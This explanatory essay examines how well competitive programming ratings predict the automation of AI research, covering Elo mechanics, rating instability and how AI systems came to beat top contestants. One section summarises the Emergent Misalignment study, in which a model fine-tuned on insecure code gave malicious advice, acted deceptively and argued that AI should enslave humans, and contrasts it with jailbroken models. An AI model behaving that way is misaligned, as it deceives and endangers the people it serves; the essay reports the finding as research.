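# What Contest Coding Ratings Do and Do Not Predict About Automating AI Research

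## What contests, software engineering and AI research each ask of a programmer

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write short programs within a time limit. In an algorithm contest, the organisers set a handful of fully specified problems, and a server marks each program right or wrong by running it on hidden tests. Regular contestants have a contest rating, a number that estimates their skill from how they finish against other rated contestants. AI systems now beat the best of them. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

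AI systems are software, and much of the work of improving them is writing and fixing code. One might therefore expect a machine that programs better than every human to be able to do AI research soon. In the strict sense, automated AI research means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human labour. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

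Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the findings of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give two reasons to care when AI research is automated. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about whether progress would then speed up or level off. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 joint report in which the American and British AI safety institutes listed the "rapid pace of change in AI development" as a source of risk. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international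 coordination. Contest results are among the most striking evidence of how far off this automation is, but how much they show depends on how closely contests resemble software engineering and AI research.

### A contest problem

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces in full "Backspace", a medium-difficulty problem from the popular contest website Codeforces. The contestant receives two strings of letters, *s* and *t*, and must determine whether someone typing *s* from left to right can end up with *t* if they may press Backspace in place of any letter. Pressing Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb".

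The statement specifies everything else: the input format, the words to print ("YES" or "NO"), a limit of 100,000 letters per string and 200,000 in all, two seconds of running time and 256 megabytes of memory. Those limits rule out the obvious program, which would try every combination of letters and Backspaces, because a string of 100,000 letters has 2^100,000 combinations.

The program compares the two strings from the end. If the current letters match, it moves one letter left in each string. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing that letter of *s*, which also deleted an earlier letter, so the program skips two letters of *s*. The answer is yes if *t* runs out first, because Backspace can clear whatever remains at the front of *s*, and no if *s* runs out first. The program needs one pass and about 25 lines of code.

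The contestant tries the program on the sample cases and submits it, and the server returns a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". According to ORAC, an Australian site for practising such problems, "time limit exceeded" often means that the contestant needs a more efficient algorithm. Because the tests are hidden, a contestant may learn that a program fails without learning why. Contests of this type typically allow about three hours for five to ten problems, or 18 to 36 minutes each, and penalise wrong submissions. The work ends once the program passes every test, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards.

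### A bug fix

Django is a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python. In March 2018 a user filed a public bug report, *SQLite database migration breaks ForeignKey constraint* (ezaquarii, 2018), about a database that became unusable after a migration, a scripted change to its structure. One table still pointed to another that no longer existed. Tim Graham, a Django developer, asked for a smaller example, and the user supplied one within about an hour. Another developer, Simon Charette, judged that the user was running migrations in a way Django had never supported and that the software should raise a clearer error. The report then saw no progress for almost nine months.

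On 4 December Florian Apolloner saw the same symptom in a very simple application and marked the ticket as a release blocker. He wrote a first patch that fixed his own case, but Charette could not reproduce the fault. Then Christoph Trassl noticed that, whichever version of Django he used, the fault appeared with version 3.26 of SQLite, the database program Django was using, but not with 3.25.3. Version 3.26 was a few days old. Charette retitled the ticket *SQLite 3.26 breaks database migration ForeignKey constraint*. Chris Lamb ran Django's test suite with Apolloner's patch (5,020 tests in 138 seconds) and got an error.

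To alter a table in SQLite, Django renamed the old table, created a new one under the original name, copied the data across and deleted the old one. SQLite 3.26 began updating references in other tables whenever a table was renamed, so those references ended up pointing to the table Django had deleted. Charette wrote a different patch, which turned on a setting that restored the earlier behaviour. Apolloner confirmed that it worked, and Graham merged it on 7 December. Django released the fix on 4 January 2019 and warned in the release notes that some users might have to rebuild their databases (Django, 2019).

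The day after the merge, Graham pointed out that the problem reported in March was a different one, still unsolved, and moved it to its own ticket. The patch had passed the tests, but it was a stopgap. Ten days after the merge, another change replaced Django's whole method of altering tables, because SQLite's documentation had described that method as incorrect all along.

In the Django project, someone with the right to merge makes the final decision on whether a fix is good enough. *Triaging tickets*, the project's guide for contributors, requires a regression test that fails without the change and passes with it, plus documentation for new features. Reviewers also ask whether the approach makes sense and whether there is a better one, a judgement the guide calls "fairly subjective".

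Some bugs are much closer to a contest problem. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse told Django exactly which pattern in the code was wrong and what to replace it with. A reviewer still sent the patch back because its tests missed a case.

### A research project

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were programs with security holes, presented without any warning to the user. On subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

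Nobody could have written a specification for this result. Owain Evans, a member of the team, told an interviewer from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he did not think anyone had predicted it and knew of no theory that would have. The researchers had to decide whether the result was real, how to measure it and which mundane explanations to rule out. One possible explanation was that the training had only removed the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, so they compared their model with "jailbroken" models, which had been trained to lose that habit. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature* that the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere. The jailbroken models complied with such requests but showed no comparable spread of bad behaviour.

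The paper came out in February 2025. By April, Evans (2025), in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, had reported that the effect was stronger in a newer OpenAI model and offered a hypothesis about its cause. A major machine-learning conference included a talk on the work in July, and *Nature* published it the following January. Reviewers accepted it at each stage, but acceptance of a finding also depends on how other researchers continue to assess it.

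| | Contest problem ("Backspace") | Bug fix (Django and SQLite 3.26) | Research project (emergent misalignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Around half an hour | Three days from reproduction to merge, a month to release | Eleven months from first paper to journal, plus the work before it |
| Specification | Complete | A symptom, partly misdescribed | None at the start |
| Existing code to understand | None | A large codebase and the database program beneath it | Training and evaluation code, and a model whose behaviour is the puzzle |
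| Feedback | Quick pass-or-fail verdict | Tests in minutes, reviewers in hours or days | Experiments that need interpreting |
| Judge of success | A server | Tests, reviewers, then a person who merges | Reviewers, then the field |
| Does the worker choose the problem? | No | Partly: users report faults, developers pick among them | Yes |

Much of the difficulty of AI research is not obvious from the last row. The work requires what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and of interpreting ambiguous results. Contests and software engineering don't require much of it.

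*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and places most of the coding in the design step. It counts safety research like the project above as part of the field, whereas Toner and colleagues count only work that makes AI more capable, but the steps are much the same under either definition. Owen interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), and they thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also expected that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up research significantly. Automating coding alone would therefore matter a lot, even if it fell well short of automating the research.

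### Benchmarks, agents and verifiable tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking rule, so anyone can compare models' scores on the same work. Contest problems can be used in benchmarks almost unchanged, but bug fixes need trimming. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark built from such fixes, uses 2,294 changes that 12 Python projects had already accepted. The model gets the text of an issue report, averaging 195 words, and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. Its patch counts as correct if it passes the tests tied to the accepted fix and others that check that existing behaviour still works.

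So before the model starts, people have already decided whether there is a bug, whose bug it is and what a fix looks like. Jimenez and colleagues also kept only changes with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The Django fix would not have met this requirement on a computer with an older SQLite, because Charette could not get a test to fail there.

Models usually attempt such work as agents, using tools such as an editor and a command line over many steps, reading the results and trying again. "Backspace" barely needs an agent, but the Django bug does because somebody had to install different versions of SQLite and see which ones broke.

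For AI, the three kinds of work differ most in how easily a program can check the result. A task is verifiable if that check is quick and easy. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it grades solutions on a scale. A contest problem has the first four, and averaging results over many problems gives the graded score that a single problem lacks. Contest problems therefore suit reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, in which a model tries many answers and earns a reward for those an automatic check accepts.

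The Django fix does worse on the fourth property because it passed the tests without solving the problem originally reported. In the research project, an automatic evaluation can count bad answers, but no program can confirm that the team has found a distinct phenomenon and explained it correctly.

Wei calls this relationship a law, though the essay gives examples and no measurement of it. "Hard to verify" also covers several different things. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the usual two-way split to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A comment published with the post expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. AI research involves both large training runs, which are expensive to check, and judgements about which research programme to pursue, which are hard to check for reasons beyond expense.

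Wei's argument implies that published results come disproportionately from the work AI learns best, because the properties that make a task easy to train on also make it easy to put in a benchmark. Toner and colleagues similarly complain that evaluations contain far too few "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, a lot of context, other people involved or success that is hard to measure. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the upper levels of AI research, meaning ideas and strategy.

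### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say a contest rating predicts something about AI research may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that if model A has a higher contest rating than model B, it will also fix more bugs or run better experiments. A correct ranking is enough for somebody choosing between the two, but both models could still be useless as researchers.

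A claim about absolute ability uses a score to infer what a model can do, for example that a model with a certain rating will take a ticket like Django's from report to merge, unaided, four times in five. This needs evidence from software engineering work, gathered under realistic conditions. Chan and colleagues note that it remains unclear how directly a score translates into productivity, even for benchmarks closer to the job than contests are. When every strong model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, it no longer ranks them, but it still shows that they can all do its tasks.

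Forecasting when AI will gain a new capability requires a measure that changes regularly, a level of that measure that corresponds to the capability, and some reason to expect the trend to continue to that level. Toner and colleagues single out the time horizon as unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because it has risen fairly steadily. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. But its steady rise does not establish what time horizon would amount to automated research. Toner and colleagues also warn that evidence about the upper levels of research may stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

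Contest ratings had a landmark everyone could recognise, the strongest human contestant, and AI has passed it. But a rating is calculated from results against rated opponents, and there are no stronger humans left for AI to compete against.

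## How a contest rating is calculated and how far it can be trusted

Codeforces adapted its ratings from the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, the chance that i finishes ahead of j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A 200-point lead raises the higher-rated player's chance to 76%. With a 400-point lead, the exponent in the formula is −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so they wouldn't change if Codeforces added 1,000 points to everybody's rating. A rating of 2,400 is therefore meaningful only relative to other players' ratings.

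### From a finishing place to a rating

A Codeforces round can have thousands of contestants, compared with two in a chess game. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2015), describes how the site calculates a contestant's expected place, which is 1 plus the sum of their chances of losing to each of the others. The 1 is included because a contestant who loses to nobody comes first. Before one top-division round in 2015, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3,503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr had a rating of 3,029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

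The rating implied by a contest result is the one at which the expected place equals the actual place. A higher rating always means a better expected place, so a computer can guess a rating and adjust it up or down until the two places match.

Suppose a newcomer competes against three people with ratings of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800:

| Newcomer's rating | Chance of losing to 2,000 | Chance of losing to 2,400 | Chance of losing to 2,800 | Expected place |
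|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,186 | 26% | 77% | 97% | 3.00 |
| 2,400 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 2.50 |
| 2,614 | 3% | 23% | 74% | 2.00 |
| 3,200 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 1.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.001 |

Second place therefore implies a rating of about 2,614, and third place about 2,186. A single place changes the implied rating by 428 points because a contest with four people provides so little information.

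Codeforces changes existing ratings more cautiously. It takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which that place would be expected, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. In the example contest, someone rated 2,400 has an expected place of 2.5. If they win, the geometric mean of 2.5 and 1 is about 1.58, which matches a rating of about 2,810, so their rating rises to about 2,605. Codeforces then makes a small correction to stop ratings from inflating over time.

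### Why the scale runs out at first place

No rating in the table matches first place. The formula gives a contestant with any finite rating some chance of losing, so the expected place is never exactly 1. Contestants rated 3,200 and 4,000 would both nearly always win this contest, so we can't tell from a win which rating is more accurate. A win does make a rating of 2,000 implausible, so it sets a lower bound on the winner's skill but no upper bound.

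The Codeforces rule still gives winners a finite rating, but the rating of someone far above the field keeps rising for as long as they keep winning. Their expected place is 1 plus a tiny amount for the risk of losing. The rule takes the geometric mean of this expected place and their actual place, which is first, and this roughly halves the tiny amount. A contestant would need about 120 more rating points to halve their risk of losing, and the rule adds half of those points. Each further win therefore adds about 60 points, minus an inflation correction of at most about ten. If an AI system won every round it entered, its rating would depend mostly on the number of rounds.

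AI systems now finish ahead of every human finalist, so such a system could improve a great deal without changing its finishing place. A rating based on places does not count its margin of victory or any problems that it alone solved, though both would give some information about its ability. Developers could extend the scale upwards by rating AI systems against each other, but the extra points would reflect only how those systems rank among themselves.

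### How much a model's rating depends on the test

A person earns a Codeforces rating by entering rounds. Most published ratings for AI models are estimates, made by running the model on problems from past rounds and working out where it would have finished. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for contest programming, states that its figure is a "contest-local rating estimate" and not an official account rating. Whoever makes the estimate has to decide which contests to use, how many attempts to allow and in what order to submit them.

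Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured how much these decisions matter. They collected 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could check every problem, a total of 260 problems. They tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4 Mini. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions, of which Division 1 is the hardest.

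The first experiment tested the effect of submission order. Codeforces penalises wrong submissions that come before a correct one, so if a model has written several programs for a problem, its score depends on the order in which they are submitted. The researchers compared the best case, in which the correct program comes first, with the worst, in which every wrong one comes before it. For Qwen3 in one Division 2 contest, the difference was 394 points, about the lead at which the higher-rated contestant should win nine times in ten. Typical differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points with three programs per problem, the fewest tested, and 70 with nine, the most.

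The choice of division made the biggest difference. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. Its ratings were low both in Division 4, the easiest division, and in Division 1, the hardest, where it scored 1,098 and 909 in two contests. Two contests per division is very few, and the results can vary widely. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2,054 in Division 1 with a standard deviation of 1,352, so its two results were about 1,900 points apart.

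The third experiment ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's mean score was 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, a difference of 349 points, while Kimi K2's mean scores stayed within 29 points of each other. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for those two runs differed by 1,348 points.

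These are the largest differences the researchers found, and some of the instability probably comes from their own set-up. Only 649 of their 13,691 test cases came from Codeforces. A language model generated the inputs for the rest, and if those missed an awkward case, a wrong program could pass. For problems with several valid answers, another model wrote the checking program. The benchmark also contains only three Division 1 contests, which matter most for strong models. Finally, the formula Zheng, Dong and colleagues print for a contestant's expected place omits the 1 that should be added. If their code does the same, a winner receives the rating that belongs to second place. That may be why MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1,500.5 in Division 4. Perhaps both beat everybody and received the highest rating possible against a weak field.

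Still, the problem also appears outside their experiments. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for the model of that name. DeepSeek later reported 1,530 for the same version. *When Elo Lies* treats the gap of nearly 500 points as unexplained, but a copy of DeepSeek's model card hosted by NVIDIA labels the lower figure "Codeforces-Div1", so part of the gap may come from using only the hardest division. The same card lists 1,930 for an updated version of the model, a gain of 400 points over the 1,530 measured on the same terms. Comparing 1,930 with the original 2,029 would wrongly suggest that the update had made the model worse.

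Developers can remove some of the luck from a contest rating. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 14 Division 1 contests with 114 problems and had the model write 32 programs for each problem. It then averaged the rating over random selections of ten programs in random order, so that the rating didn't depend on a lucky order. DeepSeek's strongest model scored 3,206, against 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model with a 38-point lead is expected to finish ahead only 55% of the time, so the lead is too small to read much into.

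Even with averaging, evaluators must choose how much test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) to allow, so a rating applies to a model with particular settings and a particular budget. The same DeepSeek model scored 2,919 at a lower reasoning-effort setting, which under the Elo formula means the higher setting would beat the lower one about 84% of the time.

### How consistent people are from one contest to the next

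Human results vary too. *Evaluating Performance Consistency in Competitive Programming* (Luo and Dickey, 2025) examines ten years of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve 10 to 13 problems. Teams advance from local regionals to a championship for their part of the world, which the study calls a superregional, and then to the World Finals.

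Luo and Dickey took every pair of teams that competed in the same two contests in one year and checked whether the same team placed higher in both. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if the first predicts the second no better than a coin toss. The share of pairs that kept their order is (tau + 1) / 2.

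| Earlier result | Later result | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regionals, Northern Eurasia | Superregional | 0.666 | 83% |
| Regionals, North America | Superregional | 0.577 | 79% |
| Superregionals, average of five | World Finals | 0.407 | 70% |
| Superregional, Northern Eurasia | World Finals | 0.521 | 76% |
| Superregional, Asia West | World Finals | 0.188 | 59% |
| Codeforces rating | World Finals | 0.596 | 80% |

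So a superregional puts only seven in ten pairs of finalists in the order they finish in at the final, even though both contests use the same kind of problem and much the same rules. The figures are low partly because only strong teams qualify, and Luo and Dickey suggest that when several of them are close in ability, their order at the top is nearly random. The Asia West figure is also based on only three years of results.

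Codeforces ratings predicted results at the finals better than any superregional did. Luo and Dickey attribute this mainly to the number of rounds behind a rating, but they also think Codeforces problems resemble those at the finals, as Northern Eurasia's do. The second explanation is an impression, because they had no measure of problem style. The comparison may also overstate Codeforces' advantage if it covers finalists from the whole world, who differ more from each other than teams from a single region do. Even so, a rating built on many rounds deserves more trust than one famous victory, for both people and AI.

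### Equal ratings, different skills

A person and a model with the same rating have usually earned it in different ways. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) rated its o3 model at around 2,700. For each problem in 12 Division 1 contests, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A trained scoring function chose ten to submit, and o3 got credit if any of them passed. People can also resubmit, but they write far fewer programs in a three-hour contest.

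Extra attempts can raise a model's rating substantially. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, rose from 1,793 with one attempt per problem to 2,334 with ten. At high effort, with one attempt and no tools, its rating was 2,116. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for running its code.

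Speed complicates the comparison further, because a Codeforces problem is worth fewer points the later a contestant solves it. One contestant can therefore reach a rating by solving hard problems and another by solving easier ones quickly. After OpenAI announced a rating of 2,727 for o3, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024) worked out what a very fast model would need to reach it. In three recent Division 1 rounds, such a model would need only certain success on problems rated 1,600 to 1,700 and a 70 to 80% chance on ones rated 2,100 to 2,400. OpenAI's later paper showed that this didn't apply to o3, because OpenAI had ignored the model's real speed and given it, for each problem solved, the median score of the people who solved it after the same number of failed attempts.

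*LiveCodeBench Pro* also found that models' ratings varied more by topic than people's, which were fairly steady. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled 584 problems by topic. o4-mini at high effort performed above grandmaster level, one of Codeforces' top ranks, in combinatorics and two other topics, but dropped to around 1,500 on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge. The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may well no longer have these weaknesses.

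The clearest examples are in OpenAI's results for o3. Codeforces also rates problems, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2,700 should solve a problem rated 2,000 about 98% of the time and one rated 3,300 about 3% of the time. On one problem rated 2,000, only one of o3's 1,162 programs was correct, and o3 failed. On one rated 3,300, 138 were correct, and o3 solved it. These are extreme cases from about a hundred problems, but they show a limit of the rating. An employer can assume that a person rated 2,700 will rarely fail easy problems, but can't assume the same about a model with that rating.

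## How AI systems came to beat the best human contestants

In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaCode, a system that finished near the middle of the field in Codeforces contests. Much of the progress since then has come from generating a huge number of programs and filtering them, and from training models to reason at length by rewarding them for programs that pass tests. Recent systems do both.

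### Generating many programs and filtering them

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a correct program for some problem. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly be correct. But ten attempts picked at random have only about a 1% chance of including a correct one, so the model also needs a way to find the correct programs without seeing the hidden tests.

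Li and colleagues built AlphaCode to do this in five steps:

1. They trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub, a website where programmers share software.
2. They trained it further on 13,328 contest problems, with correct and incorrect human solutions.
3. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The researchers put random topic and difficulty labels in the prompt to make the programs more varied.
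4. They ran every program on the sample cases in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, which was about 99% of them.
5. A second model wrote extra test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest group worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones go wrong in different ways.

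In simulations of ten contests from December 2021, AlphaCode placed on average in the top 54.3%, for an estimated rating of 1,238. Writing more programs helped, but on a set of practice problems each tenfold increase in test-time compute raised the share solved by only two to six percentage points. The best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Larger models gained more from each increase, so improving the model reduced the need for ever more attempts.

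### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

AlphaCode's filter discarded bad programs without changing the model. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks uses a similar check to train the model. In each attempt at a training problem, the model writes out its reasoning and then a program. The program typically earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning and code like those in the successful attempts.

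One widely used procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 out of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage (its distance from the average in standard deviations) of about 1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that this kind of training therefore works mainly on problems near the limit of the model's ability. Their model's attempts could also run to 255,000 tokens (words or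 pieces of words) with a single reward at the end, which makes it hard to tell which reasoning steps contributed to the result.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1 learned to break problems into parts, correct its errors and try another approach when one failed. It could also run its code before answering. Its Codeforces rating was 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, which had no such training.

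### Hand-built and learned strategies

OpenAI then entered a version called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an individual contest for school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, spread over two five-hour days. Organisers divide each problem into subtasks, such as a version with smaller inputs, and contestants can make up to 50 submissions per problem. A contestant keeps their best score on each subtask, and *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) notes that these scores can come from different submissions.

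OpenAI's engineers gave o1-ioi more reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed an elaborate version of AlphaCode's filter. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs and check that they were valid. The system grouped the programs by their outputs and ranked the groups using the sample cases, the generated tests and a trained scoring function. It then submitted the best program from the top group, starting with the hardest subtask. Each time it submitted a program from a group, it lowered that group's rank. The engineers tuned these penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

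OpenAI used no such system with the successor model, o3. It gave o3 each whole problem, had it write 1,024 programs per problem, and submitted the 50 that took the most computing power to produce.

| Model | Submissions per problem | Method of choosing them | Score at IOI 2024 (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362 |
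| o3 | 50 | Most computing power spent | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold, but its selection strategy couldn't identify them within 50 submissions, and its official score put it in the 49th percentile.

OpenAI found that o3 had learned to do some of this checking on its own. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. OpenAI concluded that such learned techniques had made the hand-built strategy unnecessary.

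The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 doesn't fully establish this, because o3 also had far more training. A fair test would use both strategies on the same model. On Codeforces, the hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, from 1,807 to 2,214, which is not much less than the further 510-point rise to 2,724 with o3. And o3 still relied on writing about a thousand programs per problem.

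### Algorithm contests in 2025 and 2026

At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants. A month later, at the World Finals of the ICPC, the contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the results archive CPHOF (2025).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected the companies' statements about the contest conditions. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, which chose what to submit. It had not trained either model specifically for the ICPC. The models had five hours, like the students, and could run code but not use the internet. Their first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming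 contest* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved.

Some competitive programmers doubted that the conditions were equal. In the comments on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, one quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Another asked how many programs the models had generated before choosing which to submit.

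In March 2026 a system called GrandCode placed first in three live Codeforces rounds. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of models that propose ideas, write programs and invent test cases to break those programs. On hard problems, the system continued reinforcement learning during the contest. Of 50 programs that passed its invented tests, 48 also passed the hidden official tests. But two of the three rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for weaker contestants. The team also entered despite Codeforces' policy against AI-generated solutions, and delayed its full set of submissions until the human contestants had nearly finished.

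The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 were a stronger test, because the organisers invited both the AI and 12 of the world's best contestants. OpenAI sponsored the event. Under AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) rules, the five problems were worth 8,300 points in total, and each wrong submission added a five-minute penalty that counted only for breaking ties. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300.

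The system was a single model with a little surrounding software that let it use extra computing power, and it had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said it had usually solved entire earlier contests in under an hour during testing. This time, it failed several times on two problems and took about three hours to solve the first of them. Przemysław Dębiak, a leading contestant known as Psyho, observed that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that this was no longer the case.

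### How NVIDIA's system beat the top score at the 2026 olympiad

OpenAI has published little about how it built its recent contest systems, but Ficek and colleagues describe NVIDIA's in detail. They began with 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from practice websites. They assembled each problem's statement, tests and some reference solutions, and kept the problem only if the tests gave consistent verdicts.

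They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out its reasoning on these problems, and fine-tuned two NVIDIA models to imitate it. The smaller model learned from 1.2 million examples and the larger one from about 478,000. Some examples showed DeepSeek's model improving an earlier solution, which was practice for the later feedback loop. They also trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

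The feedback loop, called GenCorrect, has up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge returns a score for each subtask. The next round's prompt includes these scores and three earlier programs, chosen to help the model keep what works and improve the rest. Five rounds use all 50 submissions that the rules allow.

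The researchers tested each stage on the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points. The first three rows show the average score with a single program per problem.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on worked examples | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not done |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

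Fine-tuning added 150 points to the smaller model's score and reinforcement learning only 11. The small gain is weak evidence that reinforcement learning matters little, because the run was short and used few problems, and NVIDIA had already trained the larger model with rewards of this kind before the project began. Imitation also requires a better model to imitate, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

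GenCorrect added 177 points for the smaller model and 198 for the larger one. Much of this gain came from making more attempts. If the models had written 200 programs per problem and submitted them all, they would have scored 461 and 505, almost the same as with GenCorrect. GenCorrect's main benefit was reaching that level with 50 submissions. Detailed feedback seems to help, since on the ICPC problems, where the judge says only whether a program is right, later rounds raised the larger model's average from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and then stopped helping. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) shows a similar benefit from extra attempts for another NVIDIA model, which scored 439 on IOI 2025 with at most 2,000 generated programs and 508 with at most 5,000.

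For IOI 2026, the team fine-tuned the larger model on examples from a better teacher, GLM-5.2, which raised its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 304 to 356. They then compressed the model to make it 3.7 times faster, which lowered the score to 317 but let it write many more programs in the time available. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. The system ranked them on generated tests, using a method adapted from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025).

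The system ran during the olympiad, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold medal line was 361.12. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues later repeated the contest five times with the standard version of GenCorrect. Those runs averaged 521.72, which is above the top student's score, but they ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was about three points below it.

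### Heuristic contests

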